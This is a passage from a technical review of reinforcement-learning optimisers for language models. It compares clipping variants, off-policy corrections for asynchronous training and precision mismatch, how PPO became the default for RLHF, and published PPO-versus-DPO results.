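DAPO, the successor to GRPO, keeps the lower limit at 0.8 but raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28. This "Clip-Higher" rule lets the probability of rare good tokens rise slightly further, so a token at 0.01 can reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. The rule accounted for 14 points on the AIME in VAPO's ablation. Results were less favourable in the DPPO experiments, where GRPO with the higher limit developed very high entropy in all five large set-ups. Raising the upper limit for rare tokens also did little to speed up training unless the lower limit was changed too.

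CISPO, which came with the MiniMax-M1 model, never sets a token's gradient to zero. It caps the weight on that gradient instead:

$$\min(w_t, C)\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

With $C = 3$, a good token whose ratio has reached 10 still gets a push of strength 3, where PPO would give it none. All tokens keep contributing, but nothing discourages further movement away from the old policy. In the small stability test in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, CISPO collapsed earlier than the same method without a cap. That paper proposes a competing method, and its experiments may not have used the best settings for CISPO.

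Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) clips a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If a response has two tokens with ratios of 1.5 and 0.8, the mean is about 1.10 and both tokens keep their gradients, whereas PPO would clip the first if it had a positive advantage. Averaging reduces the influence of single noisy tokens, but large changes at a few tokens can have little effect on the average.

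Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with an explicit limit on the KL divergence at each token. If the new distribution $\tilde{\pi}_\theta$ is too far from the sampling policy, the program replaces it in the loss with the closest distribution inside the limit, which has the form

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\eta \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) + \log \tilde{\pi}_\theta(a \mid s)}{\eta + 1}\right).$$

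A short numerical search finds the $\eta$ that just meets the limit. Suppose training has raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.6 to 0.8, a divergence of 0.09 nats, and the limit is 0.05. The projection lowers the probability to 0.75. Because the projection exists only during training, an extra term in the loss pulls the network's own output towards the projected distribution. Gradients pass through the projection, so tokens at the limit can still contribute to the gradient.

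The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, but 5 to 10 of them usually hold 99.999% of the probability, so the program can discard the rest with little loss of accuracy. The table shows success rates (%) for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with several ways of computing advantages.

| Advantages from | Held-out problems, clipping | Held-out problems, TROLL | Other tests, clipping | Other tests, TROLL |
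|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 | 69.1 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3 | 67.4 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
| PPO | 60.2 | 71.5 | 50.8 | 59.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 57.8 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 70.6 | 0.0 | 58.0 |

TROLL clearly outperformed clipping on problems like those in training. On the other mathematics tests, the gain was large with PPO but almost zero with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. GSPO with clipping diverged, which suggests unsuitable settings as much as a flaw in the method. On programming problems, TROLL scored 7 to 18 percentage points higher than clipping.

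TROLL's projection and PPO's clip affected roughly the same number of tokens, so TROLL's advantage did not come simply from restraining more of them. Becker and colleagues also tested Group Policy Gradient (GPG), which has no clipping. GPG was unstable on its own, but with TROLL's projection it performed as well as GRPO with TROLL.

### Clipping as a rule of thumb

Clipping can be useful even if it does not enforce a trust region. The theoretical objection to it also applies to the alternatives. The limits that work for DPPO and Trust Region Masking are far too loose for the bounds to guarantee anything, as was TRPO's limit of 0.01 nats, so the choice among these methods has to rest on experiments.

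Experiments on control tasks support clipping fairly well. Wang and colleagues found that removing it or widening the clipping range ruined training, and Engstrom and colleagues found that the average KL divergence stayed small. Other rules work better on these tasks, but the gains are moderate.

For language models, the answer depends on how much a training run reuses its data. Ahmadian and colleagues took two gradient steps per batch and found that performance did not fall when they turned clipping off. Limiting how far the policy moves becomes important in long runs with more steps per batch, where training without a trust region has collapsed. Becker and colleagues found that clipping performed worse as batches grew and the data became older, while TROLL still performed well.

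Simplicity is no longer a strong reason to prefer the clip in such runs. The simplest version of DPPO needs only the two probabilities that PPO already uses to compute the ratio, so switching takes almost no extra work. But the only comparisons that favour DPPO and TROLL come from the methods' own developers, and TROLL's cover only dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) of up to 14 billion parameters.

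## When the data come from a slightly different model

Data are on-policy if the policy being updated generated them, and off-policy if another policy did. PPO's probability ratio can correct for slightly off-policy data, but only if it uses the probability that the sampling policy actually gave each token. Large training systems often use a different value for that probability.

### Why large-scale training is never exactly on-policy

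Schulman and colleagues designed PPO for one source of off-policy data, the reuse of a batch. Asynchronous generation adds another. In a synchronous system, training can't start until the longest response in the batch is complete. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per response, so many processors sit idle while they wait for the longest responses. An asynchronous system generates and trains at the same time on separate processors, so the training data can come from an older version of the policy. In *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), new weights can arrive halfway through a response. The generator loads them and continues writing, so one response can contain text from several versions of the policy.

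The staleness of a response is the number of updates between the policy that generated it and the policy that trains on it. AReaL limits staleness by not starting new responses when generation gets too far ahead. With batches of 512 responses and a staleness limit of 4, it will have started at most $15 \times 512 = 7{,}680$ responses in total when 10 updates are complete. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that a response becomes staler both while the system generates it and while it waits in the pool. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, a survey of published systems, reports that nearly all leading developers of open-weight models train asynchronously, and that this makes training two to three times as fast.

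Even with up-to-date weights, the software causes a mismatch. Most systems generate text with a program built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as PyTorch's FSDP. The two programs do the same calculations in different orders and round the results differently, and the errors pass from layer to layer. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that identical weights could give significantly different token probabilities in the two programs. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. In their later slides, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026), they report that the largest gap grows with response length.

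### One token, three probabilities

Suppose the generating software samples the token "Wait" with probability $\mu = 0.040$. The trainer loads the same weights, reads the same text and computes a probability of $\pi_{\text{prox}} = 0.050$. After a few gradient steps, the updated policy gives the token a probability of $\pi_\theta = 0.058$. The total ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu} = \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}, \qquad 1.45 = 1.25 \times 1.16.$$

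The factor of 1.25 corrects the data, because the trainer's copy gives this token a probability a quarter higher than the generating software did. The factor of 1.16 measures how far the update has moved the policy, which clipping is meant to limit. The table shows what happens to the token if its advantage is positive and $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Method | Ratio that the program clips | Weight on the token's gradient |
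|---|---|---|
| Clip against the generating software | 1.45 | 0 (clipped) |
| Clip against the trainer's copy, no correction | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Clip against the trainer's copy, with correction | 1.16 | 1.45 |

All three are in use. The PPO loss in Thinking Machines' training service takes the probabilities from the generating software as input, so it would clip the token with this band. The open-source library verl can either recompute the probabilities or skip that step to save time, as Li (2025) explains in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*.

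In an asynchronous system, the trainer's copy of the model usually has newer weights than the copy that generated the data. The ratio $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$ then corrects for both staleness and software differences.

### Decoupled PPO

The version with both the correction and the clip is called decoupled PPO. Its objective is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\, \min\big(w_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right], \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

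Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) introduced the decoupled PPO objective in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*. They noticed that PPO uses the old policy for two separate purposes. Importance weighting needs the policy that generated the data, but limiting the update needs only some recent policy, which they call the proximal policy, because in their view what matters is how fast the policy changes.

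They tested this on 16 video games by holding data back for a fixed number of iterations before training on them. Using the recent policy for both purposes made training highly unstable after even a short delay, because the importance weights were wrong. Using the sampling policy for both slowed learning at short delays, although the extra restraint helped when the data were very old. When they used a separate policy for each purpose, performance hardly fell until the data were about 8 iterations old.

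Fu and colleagues used the decoupled objective in AReaL, taking the weights just before each training step as the proximal policy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different limits on staleness. The table gives its accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO objective (%) | Decoupled objective (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
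| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The largest gap, at a staleness of 4, is also the least trustworthy. Ordinary PPO scored 23.3% there, which is below the model's 29.3% before training, and it did much better with even older data. Each score comes from a single run, so that run may have gone wrong. The rows below it suggest a smaller benefit of 3 to 5 points. Even with the correction, accuracy falls by 5 points when there is no limit on staleness.

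Fu and colleagues trained the model in 14.8 hours, while a synchronous version of their system took 41.0 hours and verl took 33.6. Accuracy was about the same.

Decoupled PPO needs an extra pass through the model to compute $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, avoid this by interpolating between the two probabilities they already have:

$$\log \pi_{\text{prox}} = \tfrac{1}{d} \log \mu + \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{d}\big) \log \pi_\theta,$$

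where $d \ge 1$ is the staleness. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this matched the accuracy of the full computation and cut training from 16.1 hours to 14.5. Their headline speed-up of 1.8 times is relative to synchronous training, which took 26.2 hours. The synchronous run also scored far lower (0.44 against 0.62), although its data were fresher, so it may have been a poor baseline.

With this formula, the clipped ratio is the total ratio to the power $1/d$. At a staleness of 4, a good token reaches the upper limit only when its total ratio passes $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$. A-3PO clipped fewer tokens than the other methods, which its developers take as a sign of smoother updates, but the exponent alone would produce much of that reduction. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead tightens the limit for the stalest tokens, on the grounds that their data are the least reliable. No direct comparison has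 established which approach is better.

### Truncated importance sampling

Like any importance weight, the correction ratio can be so large that one token dominates the gradient. Truncated importance sampling caps it:

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu},\, C\right).$$

With $C = 2$, a token with a correction ratio of 50 still contributes its gradient, but with a weight of 2 instead of 50. The cap reduces noise but adds some bias.

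Yao and colleagues applied this to the mismatch between programs. It improved training on a 32-billion-parameter model, where the mismatch was large, but made no difference on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a small mismatch. It also let them generate text with 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but widens the mismatch, and get results as good as those from 16-bit generation. Generation took about 70% of the training time in their 32-billion-parameter runs, so making it faster can shorten training substantially.

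In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) tested the correction on much older data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on grade-school mathematics while the generator received new weights only every 96 updates. With a PPO loss and recomputed probabilities, accuracy peaked at 73% to 74% and then fell to between 10% and 28%. With truncated importance sampling, accuracy ended at 76% to 79%. When the generator received new weights every 64 updates, both methods were stable.

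The PPO loss did not protect these runs because clipping never took effect. Pan took one gradient step per batch, and the trainer computed the "old" probabilities with the same weights just before that step. Every ratio was therefore exactly 1, even though the KL divergence between the generator and the trainer had reached 7 to 9 nats per token. The clipped fraction would be zero, so monitoring it would not reveal the mismatch.

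Truncation has limits too. In another of Pan's set-ups, a programming error made the first 33 updates reuse a single batch, and every run with truncated importance sampling later collapsed to zero reward. Once each update had its own batch of the same age, the runs learned steadily. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* tested several corrections at a staleness of 12, and all of them eventually failed, though the thresholds affected when.

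Correcting each token separately also doesn't account for differences in how likely the generator and the trainer were to produce the preceding text. Multiplying the ratios over the whole response removes the resulting bias, but the product is very noisy, and Li points out that a cut-off on it affects long responses most.

### Which policy should the clip refer to?

Hilton and colleagues concluded that the clip can refer to any recent policy, but *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports that the choice matters. In its small stability test, a PPO-style method that clipped against recomputed probabilities collapsed. The paper's own method, DPPO, which limits divergence instead of the ratio, was stable until it was switched to recomputed probabilities, and then it collapsed too. The paper recommends always using the probabilities from the software that generated the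 responses. Skipping the recomputation also saves about 25% of the training compute.

The two results probably differ because the data were off-policy for different reasons. Hilton and colleagues delayed the data on purpose, and keeping the new policy close to one from many updates ago slows learning. In the DPPO test, the data were fairly fresh, and the main danger was a growing gap between the two programs. A clip based only on the trainer's own probabilities doesn't measure that gap and so can't limit it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and AReaL trained stably with a recomputed policy despite using two different programs.

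In the same paper's experiments, truncated importance sampling made collapse happen sooner, with or without a clip. The proposed explanation is that rare tokens have the most variable ratios, so the cap mostly weakens their gradients. This result conflicts with those of Yao and colleagues and of Pan. For now, there is good evidence for using truncation to treat severe mismatch, but much less for using it routinely.

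### Making the two programs agree

Another approach is to shrink the mismatch itself. Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, studied a task so simple that any working method should solve it. The reward was minus the length of the response, so the best policy stops immediately. They varied the number format in each program. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. BF16 and FP16 use 16, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range than BF16 does.

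| Trainer's weights | Trainer's arithmetic | Generator | Learning rate | Learned the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | $10^{-5}$ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |

Using more precise arithmetic in the trainer alone made training worse, because the trainer no longer matched the generator. Dirhoussi and colleagues trace the failure to what they call phantom clipping. A rounding gap of 0.19 in a token's log-probability gives a ratio of 1.21, which is outside the clipping band before the policy has changed. PPO then needlessly removes the gradient of a good token. Rare tokens have by far the largest gaps. The failure with BF16 weights probably has another cause. In that format, adding 0.001 to 1 gives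 1, so many small updates are lost.

Other remedies include using FP32 only for the model's last layer and making both programs do every sum in the same order. Yao and colleagues found that a more precise last layer helped but did not close the gap.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A tiny rounding error can change the router's choice, sending the token through different weights. According to *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, about 10% of routing decisions differ between the two programs even when the weights are identical.

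Routing replay records which experts processed each token and forces the trainer to use the same ones. Rollout routing replay copies the choices from the generating software. Vanilla routing replay copies those that the trainer made before the update, which steadies the update ratio but leaves the mismatch between the generating software and the trainer. In *EPIC*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose clipping the ratio of all the text so far, which needs no replay. The main control process needed about 4 times as much memory with vanilla replay as with their method, and about 14 times as much with rollout replay, for similar accuracy.

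Replay seems useful but not essential for these models, though many developers consider it necessary. In the DPPO experiments, DPPO without replay beat the clipped baselines with replay, and adding replay improved DPPO further.

### A second use for ratios and clipping?

*John Schulman on PPO’s second wave in the LLM era*, a one-line online summary, attributes to PPO's first author the view that ratios and clipping became useful for language models for reasons not anticipated in the 2017 paper: numerical error, asynchronous training, noise in the forward pass and effects on entropy. The summary gives no argument for this view, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

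The 2017 PPO paper used the probability ratio to take many steps on one batch, and its small robot policies gave no reason to expect that numerical error would make two programs compute different probabilities from the same weights. The trouble with asynchronous training was less surprising, since Hilton and colleagues, including Schulman, had written in 2021 that it was known to cause problems for PPO, citing OpenAI work from 2019.

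The evidence is stronger for the ratio than for the clip. Pan's runs failed without a ratio to the generating software's probabilities and succeeded with one. But importance weighting is much older than PPO, and truncated importance weighting works without PPO's clip.

The evidence on clipping is mixed. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues that clipping matters much more than importance weighting in GRPO because it restrains the update. The DPPO stability test also suggests that updates need some restraint, since methods with importance weights but no trust region collapsed. Large models are still trained with clipping. Li and colleagues note in the *EPIC* paper that DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip each token's ratio, while Ling-2.6 clips one ratio per response. But rounding errors can trigger the clip even when the policy hasn't changed, and clipping has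 no effect when probabilities are recomputed and each batch is used for only one step.

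## Why PPO became the default, and in what sense it still is

PPO became the usual optimiser for RLHF because it was part of the first recipe that clearly improved language models, and later teams copied that recipe. The papers that established it compared PPO-trained models mainly with supervised models, not with models trained by other reinforcement learning algorithms. Many developers have since dropped the value model but kept the clipped loss, so whether PPO is still the default depends on whether methods without a value model count as PPO.

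### From simulated robots to summaries

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the task could maximise a learned reward. Because they kept retraining the reward model while the policy learned, the algorithm had to cope with a changing reward, so they favoured policy gradient methods. They used TRPO for robotics tasks and the simpler A2C for Atari games. They kept the settings from ordinary reinforcement learning except for TRPO's entropy bonus, which they adjusted because TRPO relies on its trust region to keep the policy exploring, and that may not be enough when the reward changes.

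Ziegler and colleagues switched to PPO for language models in 2019. They used OpenAI's PPO code and left most of its settings at their defaults. With 5,000 human comparisons per task, labelers preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description.

Summarising went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to an article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the problem was in the reward, which PPO had optimised as intended.

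Stiennon and colleagues kept PPO but collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, so the reward model no longer changed during a run. This removed the original reason for preferring policy gradients, though nobody seems to have reconsidered the choice.

Their results were much stronger. Labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time over the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries a perfect score, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the human-written summaries.

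The PPO models wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of the larger model's lead over supervised training. With length held equal, labelers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

### InstructGPT and the assistants that followed

In the best-known RLHF result, labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result is less informative about PPO than it seems, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. With both models at 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour.

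A fairer comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had fine-tuned on human-written answers. InstructGPT won about 73% of these comparisons. But InstructGPT was also trained, through the reward model, on rankings that the supervised model never used. The gap therefore measures the combined value of the rankings and PPO, and another algorithm with the same reward model might have done as well. Ouyang and colleagues write that many other algorithms could be tried, including expert iteration, which trains a model to imitate its own best attempts.

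RLHF probably spread partly because it needed little compute compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

The same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained assistants with 13 million to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They say they used PPO "to stabilize RL training", but some runs became unstable and they stopped them early. Small models caused the most trouble, probably because nearly all the comparisons used to train the reward model involved text from 52-billion-parameter models. The reward model had therefore been trained on little text like a small model's, a problem that limiting the size of each update cannot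 fix.

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) calls PPO "the standard in RLHF literature", but Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth of five successive versions of its chat model. In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers to a prompt and is fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward score. Meta later ran PPO on the model fine-tuned this way. The third version, trained without PPO, already beat ChatGPT according to Meta's own reward models, which may favour Meta's models.

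PPO was at least practical for the 70-billion-parameter model. Each iteration took about 330 seconds, and runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations, or about 18 to 37 hours.

### Do the technical arguments single out PPO?

The usual argument for PPO starts from the fact that ordinary gradients cannot pass through sampled text. Tokens are discrete, so a response does not change smoothly with the weights, and the score cannot be differentiated back through the sampling. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives this as the reason RLHF has normally used reinforcement learning. It is a good reason to use a policy gradient, but not PPO in particular, because REINFORCE had already solved the same problem in 1992.

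Another argument is that a bad update can damage abilities a pretrained model already has. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when updates to a shared value network damaged their policy. But clipping is only one safeguard, along with low learning rates, early stopping and the reference penalty. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001. The divergence was typically under 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary. Clipping may have been enough protection, or the models may have been less easily damaged than people feared. Finding out would require a run without clipping.

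The claim that PPO is stable with little tuning matters most, because it is the one that would favour PPO over simpler policy gradients. Ziegler and colleagues' use of default settings supports it. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on both sides in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, where they added three changes, one after another, to a plain version of PPO. The table shows the dialogue score from a separate reward model and the share of introductory programming problems solved within five attempts.

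| Version | Dialogue score | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6 |
| Plain PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 |
| + a reference model that slowly follows the policy | 0.718 | 44.4 |

The claim that PPO needs "little tuning" does not hold everywhere. Plain PPO was already close to its best on dialogue, but on programming it lost more than half of the supervised model's ability and needed two fixes before it produced any gain. The task may not be the only cause of this difference, because the dialogue model had 7 billion parameters and the programming model had 34 billion.

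PPO needs only ordinary gradients, so it works with the same optimisers as the rest of language-model training. The need to use these optimisers rules out TRPO for very large networks, but not REINFORCE or A2C, which are just as easy to scale as PPO and simpler to implement.

These arguments apply to several algorithms. Only stability would distinguish PPO from the others, and the papers that established RLHF did not compare the algorithms on stability. Ahmadian and colleagues made such a comparison in 2024, on short responses, and REINFORCE-style methods did better.

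### A recipe passed from paper to paper

The same few people did much of the early work. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the 2017 experiments and on the first language-model version in 2019. Christiano and Amodei were also on the summarisation team. Alec Radford co-wrote the PPO paper and the 2019 paper, and John Schulman, PPO's first author, worked on InstructGPT. Amodei and Brown later co-wrote Anthropic's paper.

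Researchers also say openly that they followed earlier work. The InstructGPT, Anthropic assistant and Llama 2 papers all cite Stiennon and colleagues for their reinforcement learning set-up. Llama 2 used the same batch size (512), number of minibatches (8) and clipping range (0.2) as InstructGPT, although Meta's models, data and reward models were different. Bai and colleagues admit there is "no good reason" to use the raw preference score as the reward, except that earlier work had done so. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms were feasible, but they chose PPO to follow "the mainstream work".

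Shared code is a weaker explanation. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper on training with feedback from an AI model, credits Anthropic staff with building the core reinforcement learning infrastructure. PPO spread between companies mostly through people who changed jobs and through the published method.

Judging from the documents, PPO seems to have become the default through habit, since no technical contest between algorithms took place. The habit was reasonable, because a team about to train a model with tens of billions of parameters had only one recipe with published human evaluations, and trying alternatives at that size would have been expensive. But most adopters weren't choosing independently, so PPO's wide adoption is poor evidence that it was the best algorithm available.

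### DPO: the same objective without sampling

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was the first widely used challenger. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the reference penalty, in which each response's probability is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a constant $Z$. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

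$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z$ cancels in the difference. Substituting the formula into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

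Training now looks like supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons. The program doesn't generate responses or need a separate reward model or value model.

Suppose the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, and training has moved the policy to 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the difference inside the brackets is $\log(0.8/0.6) - \log(0.2/0.4) \approx 0.98$, so the predicted probability that people prefer "Canberra" is 73%. The policy is already optimal if people do prefer "Canberra" 73% of the time, but if they always prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the policy's probability of "Canberra" approaches 1.

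The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by $\beta$ times the probability the policy currently assigns to the wrong preference. That probability is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.27 in the example. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO keeps the reference model but discards the sampling policy, so it has no probability ratio between successive policies for PPO's clip to act on. The coefficient $\beta$ still sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but the loss is computed only on responses in the dataset.

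That is the basis of Xu and colleagues' main objection. In their example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only comparison in the data prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second response has probability zero, even if 90% of the probability has moved to the third, which nobody has judged. Under PPO, the policy would generate the third response during training, and the reference penalty would lower its reward.

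The example is extreme, because a real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. It still illustrates a genuine difference, since PPO tests the policy on its own responses. The same argument applies to any method that trains on fresh samples, with or without clipping.

### PPO against DPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%.

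Rafailov et al. also trained models to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO got a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier directly, so PPO evidently did not reach the optimum of its own objective. The dialogue test is less useful, because their PPO model came from a public repository and they couldn't get it to beat the untuned base model.

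Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a better-tuned PPO. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new responses, labels them and trains again. The dialogue and safety results are for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the programming results are for Code Llama with 34 billion.

| Test | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: wins against the dataset's preferred response (%) | – | 55 | 55 | 57 |
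| Safety: safe responses (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Same test: helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved (%) | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, problems solved (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

The dialogue gap is small. When GPT-4 compared the two models' responses directly, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. In the safety comparison, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful.

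The programming results provide little evidence about learning from human judgments, even though they look decisive. PPO received a reward from running test cases on its own programs, whereas DPO learned from existing pairs of correct and incorrect programs. DPO's score of zero came from a model that had begun to write meaningless code, which shows that one way of applying DPO can fail badly. PPO didn't always help either. With a 7-billion-parameter model on APPS, it solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, while the supervised model solved 30.0%.

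The most careful comparison is in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Ivison and colleagues used the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same preference data for both methods. The starting model's overall score, an average across six kinds of skill, was 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (web votes) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (volunteers) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
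| HH (paid labelers) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI judgments) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI judgments) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. Changing the data shifted scores by more than 6 points with either method, so a developer with limited time would gain more from improving the comparison data than from replacing the algorithm.

Averaged across the five datasets, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on programming and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but almost all of that difference comes from Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe (67.3, compared with 79.4 for PPO). On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other on safety.

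In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, PPO gained only a small part of the improvement available from a better reward model, although it ought to benefit in particular because it depends on the reward model throughout training. When they replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%, but the overall score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. When they used the same reward models to pick the best of several responses from the supervised model, the larger one nearly doubled the gain, from 5.8 to 10.3 points.

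However, when Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama on the HH data, DPO beat PPO by 30 points. A ranking that changes this much between research groups must depend heavily on how well each group ran PPO. Overall, PPO has a small advantage over DPO on preference data when it is well tuned, but can lose by a wide margin when it is not.

### Two meanings of "PPO"

By 2025, much of the debate had moved to reasoning models, and "PPO" had become ambiguous. It could mean the full method used for InstructGPT, with a value model, a separate advantage for each token, and the clipped loss, or only the clipped loss. In the narrower sense, GRPO is a variant of PPO that computes its advantages from a group of responses.

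| Method | Value model | Ratio to the sampling policy | Can the clip remove a gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO as in InstructGPT, VAPO | Yes | Per token | Yes |
| GRPO, DAPO | No | Per token | Yes |
| GSPO | No | Per response | Yes |
| CISPO | No | Per token, with a cap | No |
| DPO | No | None | No clip |

CISPO falls outside even the narrow sense, because its cap never removes a gradient.

Sometimes the name "PPO" refers to neither. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) use "PPO-off-policy-k" for a schedule in which the system generates a batch and then makes $k$ updates on successive parts of it. Their loss resembles GRPO's, and they use no value model.

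### What a large study of recipes found

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out which choices matter as reinforcement learning gets longer. They fitted each run's success rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the computation used so far, $R_0$ is the starting success rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it climbs. With $B = 1$, a run has made 80% of its gain at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 91% at ten times. A method that climbs faster can lead in a short test and still have the lower ceiling, and most comparisons between PPO and its rivals have been short tests.

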